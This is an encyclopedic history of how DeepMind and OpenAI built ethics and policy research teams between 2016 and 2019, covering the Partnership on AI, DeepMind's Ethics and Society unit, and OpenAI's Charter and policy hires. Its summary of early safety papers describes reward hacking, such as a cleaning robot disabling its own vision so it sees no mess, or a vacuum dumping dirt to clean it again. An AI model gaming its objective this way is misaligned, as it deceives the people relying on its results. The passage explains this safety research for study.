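# How DeepMind and OpenAI built policy and ethics research teams, 2016 to 2019

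## The two laboratories and the questions they faced by 2016

DeepMind and OpenAI are research laboratories that build artificial intelligence (AI). DeepMind, in London, belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. OpenAI, in San Francisco, began as a nonprofit. Between 2016 and 2019 both hired people to study the social, legal and political effects of AI. DeepMind opened a research unit called Ethics and Society in October 2017. OpenAI hired one person for communications and policy in August 2016 and later built a policy research team, which helped decide how to release the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Both laboratories also had separate technical teams that worked on making AI systems safe.

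### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Private investors funded it at first, including Founders Fund (Peter Thiel's venture firm), a trust led by Elon Musk, and Skype co-developer Jaan Tallinn, according to City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal*. Google bought the company in January 2014 and paid for its research from then on. Reports of the price ranged from $400 million to $650 million. As part of the deal, Google promised an ethics board.

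By February 2016 DeepMind had about 200 research scientists and engineers. In a lecture at Oxford that month, Hassabis (2016) compared DeepMind to the Apollo program and described its mission as solving intelligence, then using it to solve everything else. The goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Hassabis contrasted this with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in the 1990s but could not have played noughts and crosses without a complete rewrite. DeepMind's programs learned from raw data. One system had learned to play a range of Atari games from the pixels on the screen, using the same settings for every game. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, had beaten the European champion five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to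 one.

Hassabis also told the Oxford audience that DeepMind planned to apply these methods in health care, robotics and smart assistants, where mistakes have more serious consequences than in games. In the last minute of the lecture, he said that human-level AI was decades away but that the debate about using it responsibly should start at once. Because the talk was for computer scientists, it is weak evidence of the company's priorities, and the remark mainly shows that he considered the subject unsettled.

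Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. In the announcement OpenAI (2015) gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any need to earn a financial return. The founders argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading institution willing to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. They said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents. (OpenAI set out its principles at more length in 2018, in a document it named the Charter.)

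The donors were Altman, Brockman, Musk, Thiel, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. Musk and Thiel had also been early backers of DeepMind. Together the donors had committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Musk, whom an Associated Press report carried in PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (2026) calls the primary funder, gave about $38 million from December 2015 onward. He made quarterly donations and paid the rent on an office building, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. These figures came up in a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, without ruling on the merits, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon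 Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. It is therefore still unsettled what the founding promises obliged anyone to do.

The wording of those promises differs between copies of the announcement. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release on the day it came out, and in that copy OpenAI wants AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's website, under the same date, the sentence now ends "as possible". Somebody at OpenAI most likely edited the page later.

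### Four kinds of work

OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that human-level AI could damage society if people built or used it incorrectly. Building AI and using it require different expertise, but people often use the words "safety", "ethics" and "policy" without distinguishing between the two.

Technical safety research is work on algorithms and training methods meant to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Suppose designers train a program to write articles by rewarding it each time a reader finishes one. A safety researcher would ask whether the program will learn to invent quotations because they keep people reading, and how to change the training so that it stops.

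Policy research is the study of how laws, institutions, agreements and company rules should govern AI. A policy researcher might ask whether the makers of an AI program should publish it at all, or whether a regulator could enforce a law requiring labels on machine-written news.

Ethics research is the study of what is right or fair in building and using AI, drawing on philosophy, law and social science. One question could be what the makers of an AI system owe to the journalists whose articles they used to train it.

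Public policy work is a company's dealings with legislators and regulators, including lobbying. If a parliamentary committee is drafting the labelling law, someone at the company has to decide whether to support it and what to tell the committee.

Policy researchers try to find out which rules would work and may settle on one that their company dislikes, while public policy officers speak for the company. The two jobs are easy to confuse because both can produce a memo about the same bill. In a small organisation one person may do both, so an outsider can learn very little about the person's work from the job title.

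### The division on paper

Before either laboratory had a team for legal, ethical and policy work, two documents had separated that work from technical work. The first was an article that grew out of a 2015 conference on the future of AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote it with Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on beneficial AI. The Future of Life Institute hosted an open letter based on the article, which gathered more than 8,000 signatures. The article appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015, and its authors posted it online in February 2016.

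In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) divided the short-term agenda into economics, "Law and Ethics Research", and computer science. Under economics, they asked which jobs machines would take over first and which policies could soften the effects. The legal and ethical questions covered liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and the professional duties of computer scientists. They noted that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 yearly road deaths in the United States, the makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. They also suggested criteria for judging a proposed policy, such as whether anyone could verify compliance, whether the policy would reduce risk, and whether it could adapt as circumstances changed.

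The computer science part had four headings:

- Verification: proving that a system meets its formal specification.
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave badly anyway.
- Security: preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control: keeping meaningful human control once the system is running.

Russell and colleagues illustrated validity with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can follow that order by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt repeatedly. Their section on the long term, when AI might surpass people at most tasks, repeats the four technical headings but has no separate headings for law, ethics or economics.

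The second document, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), appeared in June 2016. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, a Google research group separate from DeepMind, and one, John Schulman, worked at OpenAI; the other two were at Stanford and Berkeley. The paper had a narrower scope than the first document. It covered only accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. It sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems.

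Two of the problems arise when designers give the robot the wrong objective. It may knock over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room (negative side effects), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean (reward hacking). A third, scalable oversight, arises when the designers know what they want but cannot practically check the robot's work often. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, for example, but it cannot ask about every object. The last two problems concern learning. A robot can experiment with ways to mop, but it should never try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and behaviour it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

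Work on side effects illustrates what technical safety research looked like in 2016. Designers cannot penalise a robot separately for each item it might break, because there are too many items. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty on change, d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the present state of the environment, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀. A robot trained this way would resist every change in the room, including changes made by people. A better version compares the future under the robot's chosen actions with the future in which it does nothing, so that only the robot's own effects count against it. But doing nothing can be harmful, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues proposed using a known safe course of action as the baseline instead, and warned that the result could still depend heavily on how designers represent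 the environment and measure distance. They presented these ideas as preliminary.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covers harms other than accidents only briefly. It expresses strong support for work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but does not pursue these subjects in detail. Near the end it lists six related topics with a single question for each. The policy question is how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning. If a news-writing program invents a quotation because its training rewarded lively copy, that is an accident. When a propagandist uses the program to produce false stories and it works exactly as designed, the harm belongs under "abuse", another of the six topics. Later researchers have questioned how well the paper's definitions fit practice, even for accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024)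 takes three of the original paper's five problems, finds a real case for each, and looks for aspects that existing frameworks handle poorly.

Leaders of both laboratories knew these texts. Russell and colleagues thanked Hassabis for feedback, and Amodei and colleagues thanked Legg and Sutskever, who was by then OpenAI's research director. These acknowledgements do not prove that any of them planned to hire along the same lines, but in August 2016 OpenAI's list of new staff included both Dario Amodei, whom it described as a main co-author of the accidents paper, and Jack Clark, a journalist whose duties would include policy.

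### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI was the first joint body in which the two laboratories took up social questions. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the nonprofit on 28 September 2016, and DeepMind took part from the first day. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, wrote that DeepMind had worked with the five companies to create it, and hoped it would produce best practices on the hardest ethical issues in the field. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, reported that DeepMind also filled Google's place on the planned ten-member board. The companies had five seats, and the other five were for people from universities and nonprofits.

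The founders said that the Partnership would conduct research and recommend practices on fairness, transparency, privacy and the reliability of AI systems, and that it did not intend to lobby governments. In the terms above, it would do ethics, policy and some technical research and leave public policy work to its members. This division was less clear in practice. Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016) reported that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, one of the founders, expected the research to help regulators see where regulation might be appropriate. It also pointed out that the member companies had plenty of lobbying power. Parloff, a reporter, inferred from the companies' commercial position that the venture aimed at least partly to defuse public fears about AI, though he had no inside evidence of their motives. Some of the Partnership's own recruits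 were wary too. Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, who joined the board in January 2017, said she would leave if it proved toothless.

OpenAI joined the Partnership on AI a few months after DeepMind. *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group* (Vanian, 2017) listed OpenAI's representative among the new board members in January 2017. *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (Nextgov, 2017) identified the representative as Amodei and reported that the new members' organisations were not yet officially affiliated. By May 2017 the Partnership counted OpenAI among its existing nonprofit partners, so OpenAI formally joined between January and May. Amodei was a technical safety researcher, although the Partnership was concerned largely with ethics and policy.

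### The surviving evidence

Announcements and job descriptions record what each laboratory said it intended, in wording it could later edit. Published papers leave out advice given only internally. The release of GPT-2 is well documented, but it is only one decision, and most of the documents come from the people who made it. Regulators and reporters worked from outside with limited access. Staff and author lists don't show how much influence each person had. Former employees' accounts rely on memory and may reflect their own interests, and studies across several companies usually don't identify interviewees' employers.

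## Founding records: DeepMind's Ethics and Society unit

DeepMind opened its Ethics and Society research unit on 3 October 2017. Its leaders, Verity Harding and Sean Legassick, announced it on the company's blog in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017). They gave the unit two aims: to help people who build technology put ethics into practice, and to help society foresee and steer the effects of AI. The first aim calls mainly for ethics research and the second for policy research.

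The unit's staff would conduct their own research and fund outside studies, combining the humanities and social sciences with technical advice from elsewhere in DeepMind. They would also hold public discussions, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017). Legassick and Harding acknowledged existing work on these subjects, citing Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal justice algorithms and Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo's examination of AI's effects on social systems. They wrote that DeepMind's premise was that AI should stay under "meaningful human control" and serve socially beneficial purposes. They presented what this meant in practice as a question for research.

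### Leaders and staff

AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017) describes Harding as a former special adviser to Nick Clegg, Britain's former deputy prime minister, who then became a policy manager at DeepMind, and Legassick as a policy adviser to the company. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) instead says that Harding had led public policy for Google's European business and that Legassick was a technology consultant. Both accounts may be right, since Harding could have moved from Google to DeepMind, and a consultant can advise a company on policy. If SiliconANGLE was right, Harding had recently spoken for Google to European governments, and she now directed research whose conclusions Google might dislike.

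AI Business and International Business Times UK both reported that DeepMind had been preparing the unit for 18 months, so work on it began around April 2016. Several reporters linked the launch to the Royal Free dispute, over DeepMind's use of patient records from a London hospital. Preparations were well advanced by the time Britain's information commissioner ruled in 2017 that the project had broken privacy law. But journalists had exposed the data sharing in 2016, so the dispute could still have shaped the plans.

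The unit started with eight full-time staff. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* called them "researchers", while BrainStation's *DeepMind's New Research Team is Diving into AI Ethics* called them "technologists". International Business Times counted the unit's six outside advisers among the eight, which can't be right if the eight worked for DeepMind full time.

DeepMind planned to expand the unit to about 25 people within a year. Quartz took this to mean 25 full-time employees, and SiliconANGLE wrote that DeepMind wanted to triple the staff of eight. AI Business, however, counted the outside advisers in the figure, which would mean about 19 employees. It is unclear whether the unit ever reached either number. Neither DeepMind's *2017* (2017), a review of the year published that December, nor its *We want AI to benefit the world*, a later, undated web page about its safety and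 ethics work, gives a headcount for the unit.

### The Fellows

The outside advisers had the title of Fellows. Press reports put their number at six, and DeepMind named five of them in its review of the year:

- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford and director of its Future of Humanity Institute, known for his work on existential risk and superintelligence.
- Christiana Figueres, a climate change specialist.
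- James Manyika, a researcher who chaired the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm.
- Diane Coyle, an economist.
- Jeffrey Sachs, an economist at Columbia University who works on development.

The Fellows were unpaid, according to International Business Times. They could therefore criticise DeepMind or resign without losing a salary, and the resignation of someone as well known as Figueres would have embarrassed the company. But they had careers elsewhere and probably little time to follow individual projects.

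The Fellows' role was advisory. DeepMind asked them for "oversight, critical feedback and guidance" on the unit's research strategy and programme of work, in a passage quoted in Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence* (2023). (The page is dated August 2023 but describes the launch as recent.) That wording let the Fellows influence what the unit studied but gave them no say in what DeepMind built. Legassick and Harding mentioned no vote for the Fellows, no right to see internal documents and no plan to publish their advice. They credited the Fellows with one specific contribution, which was helping to write the unit's principles alongside other academics and people from civil society.

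### Five principles

Digital Watch's *DeepMind launches Ethics & Society Unit* lists the principles by name, and Tom's Hardware's *DeepMind Will Research How To Keep AI Under Control, For Society's Benefit* explains what each involved:

- Social benefit: AI should serve the global social and environmental good. The unit would study how AI could improve lives and make societies fairer, and how to keep racial bias of the kind already found in criminal justice software out of other systems.
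- Rigorous and evidence-based: the unit would submit its papers to peer review.
- Transparent and open: DeepMind would disclose how it funded research and would not use grants to influence the researchers who received them.
- Diverse and interdisciplinary: the unit would seek views from outside technical fields.
- Collaborative and inclusive: it would maintain a public dialogue, because AI would affect everyone.

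The first principle is about AI itself, and the other four mostly concern how to conduct research. TechCentral.ie presented the principles as a guide to future AI research, which would include the work of DeepMind's engineers, while Digital Watch presented them as a guide to the unit's work. The second reading fits the announcement better, because Legassick and Harding had just described the unit's research when they introduced the principles as a guarantee of the rigour, transparency and social accountability of "our work". Under either reading, DeepMind did not promise to act on what the unit found.

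### Six research themes

The unit's programme had six themes: privacy, transparency and fairness; economic impact; governance and accountability; managing AI risk; AI morality and values; and the use of AI on the world's complex challenges. SiliconANGLE reported one question that fits the first theme, how to ensure that AI systems uphold their users' rights, and one that fits the second, what the economic effects of AI would be. International Business Times UK reported that automation was the main economic concern. One example of a governance and accountability question, from a project that DeepMind later paid for, is what complaints or appeals process would let a person hold an organisation to account for an automated decision.

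The theme of managing AI risk came closest to long-term safety. BrainStation reported two questions that fit this theme: what new risks to society appear when AI systems start to interact with one another and with existing human systems, and how people can remain in control. Nick_Robinson, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that DeepMind had divided AI risk into "misuse and unintended consequences". The theme was therefore broader than *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which covered only accidents.

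The question of control also overlapped with the work of DeepMind's separate technical safety team. In December 2017, DeepMind wrote that this team was developing practical ways to keep future systems dependable and under meaningful human control, a phrase also used in the unit's founding announcement. Technical researchers could look for training methods that keep a system responsive to its operators, while the unit could ask which decisions people ought to keep for themselves. Tom's Hardware gave an example of why it is hard to decide what people should control. A hospital might at first have a person approve every medicine that an AI system selects. Twenty years later, it might let the system distribute 95% of medicines without supervision, and nobody would be watching closely enough to catch a bug or a hack.

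The topic of AI morality and values also related to long-term safety, because even if technical researchers could make a system do what its designers intended, somebody would still have to decide what the designers should intend. Bostrom, who advised the unit as a Fellow, had written about machines more intelligent than people.

The unit had limited responsibility for the ethics of AGI. According to Quartz, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman told Wired UK that an internal ethics board, whose membership DeepMind kept secret, handled that subject. He described AGI as a long-term problem, 10 to 30 years away. The unit's announced topics were mostly more immediate, including algorithmic bias, accountability and autonomous weapons.

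### Partners and grants

DeepMind launched the unit with nine partners, which BrainStation described as academic institutions, nonprofits and charities. BrainStation named the University of Bath's Institute for Policy Research and the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, was one of two other organisations that began projects with DeepMind at about the same time and may have been among the nine. It announced on 4 October 2017 that it and DeepMind would produce public lectures on AI research and its consequences for society (Royal Society, 2017). The lectures ran throughout 2018 with DeepMind's support, according to the Royal Society's *You and AI*.

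The other was the RSA (Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce), a charity whose work with DeepMind is the best documented of these partnerships. In its launch post, the RSA wrote that the two organisations would "co-produce" events and that the RSA would run citizens' juries on AI in criminal justice and democratic debate. In a citizens' jury, members of the public question experts over several days and then answer a set question. When a reader asked in the comments how independent the project was from DeepMind and Alphabet, the RSA replied that its own team would run it, with an advisory board independent of both companies.

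The RSA's later publications are consistent with that answer. In the project's first report, *Artificial Intelligence*, Balaram, Greenham and Leonard thanked the Ethics and Society programme for its "generous support". They had surveyed the British public with the polling company YouGov and found that 32% knew that organisations used AI to make decisions, and 9% knew of automated decision systems in criminal justice. In 2019 the RSA stated that DeepMind had commissioned the jury but taken no part in devising or delivering it. It listed nine advisory board members, including people from Accenture and Samsung, and none with an affiliation to DeepMind or Google.

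By then the jury's case studies were recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice. The healthcare case focused on InnerEye, a tool that marks anatomy on scans to help doctors find tumours. DeepMind had its own hospital app, Streams, which was at the centre of the Royal Free dispute. The healthcare case shows that the unit's money could pay for a serious public discussion of AI in hospitals that centred on someone else's product. The choice of InnerEye is not evidence that DeepMind steered the jury away from Streams, because the RSA designed the sessions.

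DeepMind also held smaller events. According to DeepMind, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League discussed algorithmic bias at a session at Wired Live in 2017, and experts from Article 36, Human Rights Watch and the British armed forces discussed limits on autonomous weapons. In autumn 2018, Involve, a charity that promotes public participation, ran three half-day roundtables with DeepMind for people planning public discussions of AI.

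DeepMind wrote on its later page that it also gave "unrestricted financial grants" to several universities. An unrestricted grant lets the recipient choose how to spend the money, so it fits the promise not to influence researchers, although a university that hopes for another grant may still be careful. The page doesn't name the universities or give the amounts, and the RSA's acknowledgement doesn't give a sum either. DeepMind may have disclosed the figures elsewhere, but these records fall short of the openness about funding that the third principle promised. Without the universities' names, nobody could check whether a Fellow's employer received a grant.

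### Suleyman's part

Suleyman set up the unit within DeepMind. Legassick and Harding did not mention him in the announcement, and in his public statements that week he said more about why he wanted the unit than how he created it. He wrote on Twitter that understanding the social impact of AI and putting ethics into practice was "essential", BrainStation reported. He told Wired that he wanted AI systems in production to be "our highest collective selves" and to respect human rights and the equality and civil rights laws of the past 60 years, according to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017).

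By "in production" Suleyman meant systems already in use, which were his responsibility. As head of applied AI, he oversaw bringing DeepMind's technology into Google's products, and in 2016 he had launched DeepMind Health, the division behind Streams. His interest in the subject predated the unit. He had once worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London, and shortly before the unit opened he was one of 116 technology leaders from 26 countries who asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. But Suleyman, the unit's sponsor, also ran the part of DeepMind that had most recently been in trouble, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the unit reported to him or to someone further from the products.

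### Budget, access and power

In the announcement, Legassick and Harding did not state the unit's budget, staff costs or spending on outside research, and they did not say how long the funding would last.

They were also vague about the unit's access to DeepMind's projects. The aim of helping technologists put ethics into practice suggests regular contact with engineers. They wrote that technical insights from DeepMind's team would inform the research, which describes engineers helping with the unit's studies but does not give the unit a right to inspect a product or see plans before a launch. On the later page, DeepMind wrote that its ethicists and policy researchers worked closely with the AI research team to understand how technical advances would affect society and to reduce risk. This is better evidence of access, though it comes from the company and includes no example of a project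 that changed as a result.

The announcement does not mention any power to delay or stop a project. SiliconANGLE reported that the unit would write ethical guidelines for DeepMind's work. It also suggested that an in-house team could help prevent further misuse of DeepMind's technology, but this was the reporter's own expectation. DeepMind did rule out some uses of AI. For instance, it signed public pledges against lethal autonomous weapons, which it presented as part of a general approach shared by its safety, ethics and public engagement teams. The pledges show that the company was willing to accept limits, but not whether the unit could impose them.

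### Doubts at the launch

Some reporters thought DeepMind wanted to improve its image. The Drum's *Google's DeepMind tackles ethical & societal dilemmas of AI with new grouping* (2017) called the launch "something of a PR push" after the Royal Free dispute, and TechCentral.ie expected it to repair some of the damage. Agence France-Presse, in IndustryWeek's *Alphabet's DeepMind Forms Ethics Unit for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), described the unit as one of the technology industry's efforts to calm fears that AI would escape human control. None of them cited evidence from inside DeepMind about its motives, though 18 months of planning would not rule out publicity as one of them.

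Quartz raised the more practical objection that there was no sign the unit would examine DeepMind's own work. The announcement only partly addresses this. Legassick and Harding hoped to "challenge assumptions—including our own", and DeepMind promised to publish all of the unit's research. But challenging assumptions need not involve examining particular products, and the promise to publish research might not cover advice that staff give colleagues in private. Quartz first wrote that it was uncertain how DeepMind reviewed the ethics of its hospital partnerships, then withdrew the sentence because an independent panel had existed since February 2016. DeepMind could reasonably reply that it had assigned scrutiny of its health work to others, but that would also mean the new unit was not responsible for it.

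Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch doubted that a company could study the ethics of a technology impartially while trying to profit from it, Silicon Republic reported. She asked who was funding the unit and how DeepMind would ensure its impartiality. She also called on the company to name the members of its secret ethics board or explain why it would not. Peer review, open publication and the rule on grants partly addressed her concern about impartiality. They protected the quality of the studies the unit decided to do, but DeepMind's employees still chose the subjects, and none of these measures dealt with the board's secrecy.

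The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that examines ethical questions in biology and medicine, accepted in a blog post that the unit would be an important source of knowledge. But the post argued that an internal unit could not be independent enough to build public confidence. The Council had some interest in the comparison, because the trade association techUK had just proposed a national body for data and AI modelled on it, though the Council said it did not want the role itself. DeepMind said in December that society needed places to discuss the effects of AI both inside and outside companies, and gave the Partnership on AI as an example of an outside one. The Nuffield post instead suggested that the Royal Society and the British Academy's work on data governance was a likelier source of expert advice on ethics. The Royal Society was by then preparing its lecture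 series with DeepMind.

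## Founding records: OpenAI's policy team

OpenAI built its policy team gradually, starting with Jack Clark, a journalist. In its August 2016 staff announcement, OpenAI named him Strategy and Communications Director and wrote that he would help with "community outreach, policy, communications, and strategy". Everyone else on the list was a researcher or an engineer, including the safety researcher Dario Amodei. Two of Clark's four duties, outreach and communications, meant speaking for OpenAI, and OpenAI did not mention policy research in the announcement.

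Clark had reported for Bloomberg since 2014, covering Google, AI and Amazon's cloud business, according to Business Insider's *A Bloomberg tech journalist is leaving to join Elon Musk's $1 billion AI company* (2016). He had written about technical methods, such as ways for robots to learn by trial and error, and about diversity in the field. Before starting at OpenAI, he planned to study machine learning and drive tractors in England.

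By 2017 OpenAI also had a policy and ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who is almost certainly the same person as Michael Page. *Michael Page*, a profile by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a former litigator with a Cornell law degree who had held that post. The Org's profile, *Page Hedley*, describes the same career.

In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described Hedley's advice. According to Landymore's summary, *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, Hedley suggested an international body for countries to cooperate on AI safety and avoid an arms race. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman reportedly raised the opposite idea of playing powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps through a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Clark described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which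 not funding OpenAI would feel dangerous to any nation. The leadership dropped the plan months later, after some employees threatened to quit.

OpenAI called this characterisation of the discussions "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against each other*. Hedley was also recalling a dispute from almost nine years earlier. If the account is accurate, an adviser could argue a case to OpenAI's leaders in 2017, but the threat of resignations influenced them more.

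### Clark's testimony to Congress

Clark still had his original title on 18 April 2018, when he testified before a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee. By then his work centred on policy and strategy, according to the House biography for the hearing. He had joined a task force on AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He also helped run the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in the field, and wrote a weekly newsletter, Import AI, for more than ten thousand readers.

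*Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) covered ethical norms, the workforce, and the measurement and forecasting of AI progress. Clark argued that developers and governments should agree on shared ethical norms, which could later become templates for law. He noted that many AI techniques have both good and bad uses. For example, a method that finds tumours in X-rays can also help someone surveil or target people. He doubted that traditional controls would work on such methods, because they are software that spreads easily, runs on ordinary computers and has developers all over the world. He wanted developers to imagine how an attacker would use their work, and to think carefully before releasing anything that was trivial to misuse. As a warning, he cited deepfakes, which at the time mostly put celebrities' faces into pornographic films but could just as easily show a politician.

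Clark's evidence that norms work came from research on bias. He wrote that when researchers exposed biased AI systems, the operators usually made substantive changes even though no law required it. He gave no figures, and the comparison is imperfect because a company can find and fix bias in its own system, while a developer may never learn that a stranger has misused published code.

The part on the workforce covered the shortage of AI researchers and the effects of automation on jobs. Berkeley received 474 applications for PhDs in AI in 2011 and admitted 13 students; by 2018 it had 2,229 applications and admitted 46. Companies were also hiring people away from universities. Clark recommended more funded PhD places, including for foreign students, and support for companies that grow out of university research. On automation, he cited forecasts that disagreed on whether AI would create more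 jobs than it destroyed. For 2020, the World Economic Forum expected a loss of about 7 million jobs and a gain of 2 million, while the research firm Gartner expected a loss of 1.8 million and a gain of 2.3 million. Clark concluded that disruption was likely either way and recommended more government spending on retraining.

Such disagreements were one reason he wanted better measurement. Companies kept the performance of their self-driving cars secret, nobody had standard environments for testing robots, and governments knew little about where organisations were using AI. He proposed more public competitions, like those that the US military's research agency DARPA had run. He also proposed long-term funding for one agency to measure AI, and suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already developed technical standards.

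None of these recommendations would have imposed requirements or restrictions on OpenAI. Clark criticised the secrecy of self-driving car companies, for example, but did not ask Congress to make them disclose their data. More PhD graduates would also have helped AI laboratories recruit. But a government that made its own measurements of AI would have depended less on what companies told it.

The testimony also shows that OpenAI used the word "policy" loosely in 2018. Clark was doing public policy work by testifying, but much of what he told the subcommittee came from policy research. He listed "public policy work" among OpenAI's research contributions, next to its algorithms and program for playing the video game Dota 2.

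### The Charter

Clark attached OpenAI's new Charter to his testimony and argued that it should become more normal for companies to commit publicly to standards. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others build it. The Charter grouped its commitments under four headings.

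Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It wrote that its primary fiduciary duty, a duty to act in another's interest, was to humanity. A client can sue a lawyer for breaching such a duty, but it is much less clear who could sue on humanity's behalf. OpenAI also expected to need substantial resources, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

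Under "Long-term safety", OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. OpenAI left the details to agreements in each case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

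To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to decide whether a rival's values and precautions were good enough, and estimate the rival's chance of success from whatever the rival chose to reveal. Both judgements would be difficult, and OpenAI would have strong reasons to continue its own work while making them. A laboratory that wanted to keep competing could conclude, perhaps sincerely, that its rival was not careful enough to qualify.

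It is also uncertain whether the promise still holds. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI but did not repeat the promise. He wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. But OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, with the commitments worded exactly as in the copy that Clark gave Congress.

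Under "Technical leadership", OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal with AGI's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". On this view, policy researchers are more useful inside a laboratory that builds powerful systems. But each laboratory at the cutting edge also adds a competitor to the race that OpenAI feared.

Under the last heading, "Cooperative orientation", OpenAI promised to cooperate actively with other research and policy institutions. It also changed its position on openness. In 2015 the founders had strongly encouraged researchers to publish. In 2018 OpenAI still published most of its AI research, but it now expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. OpenAI acted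 on this publicly stated expectation ten months later, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2. The Charter gave no test for deciding what to withhold, so the staff had to work that out.

### Researchers join the team

OpenAI hired most of its researchers on such questions in 2018 and 2019. The first was Miles Brundage, who writes on his website that he joined the policy team as a research scientist in 2018, after two years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had studied political science and worked at ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy research. In 2019, while at OpenAI, he completed a PhD at Arizona State University on the human and social dimensions of science and technology. He also sat on an outside ethics board for Axon, which makes police equipment, a role similar to that of DeepMind's Fellows.

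Amanda Askell, a philosopher, joined OpenAI in November 2018, according to a copy of her Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, *Amanda Askell*. She had just finished a PhD at New York University on infinite ethics, which concerns how to rank possible worlds that contain infinitely many people. The Berkman Klein Center's page, *Amanda Askell*, gives her title as research scientist in ethics and policy and lists "safety via debate" among her subjects, a technical safety method in which two AI systems argue about a question and a human judges which said the most true and useful thing. Her work therefore covered ethics, policy and technical safety.

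Irene Solaiman was both a researcher and a public policy manager at OpenAI by 2019, according to Innovators Under 35's *Irene Solaiman*. The OECD's profile *Irene Solaiman* lists a master's degree in public policy from Harvard, an undergraduate degree in international relations, and a research background in social impact and fairness. She later led OpenAI's public policy work. Her job title combined AI policy research with representing the company to policymakers more clearly than any other early staff member's.

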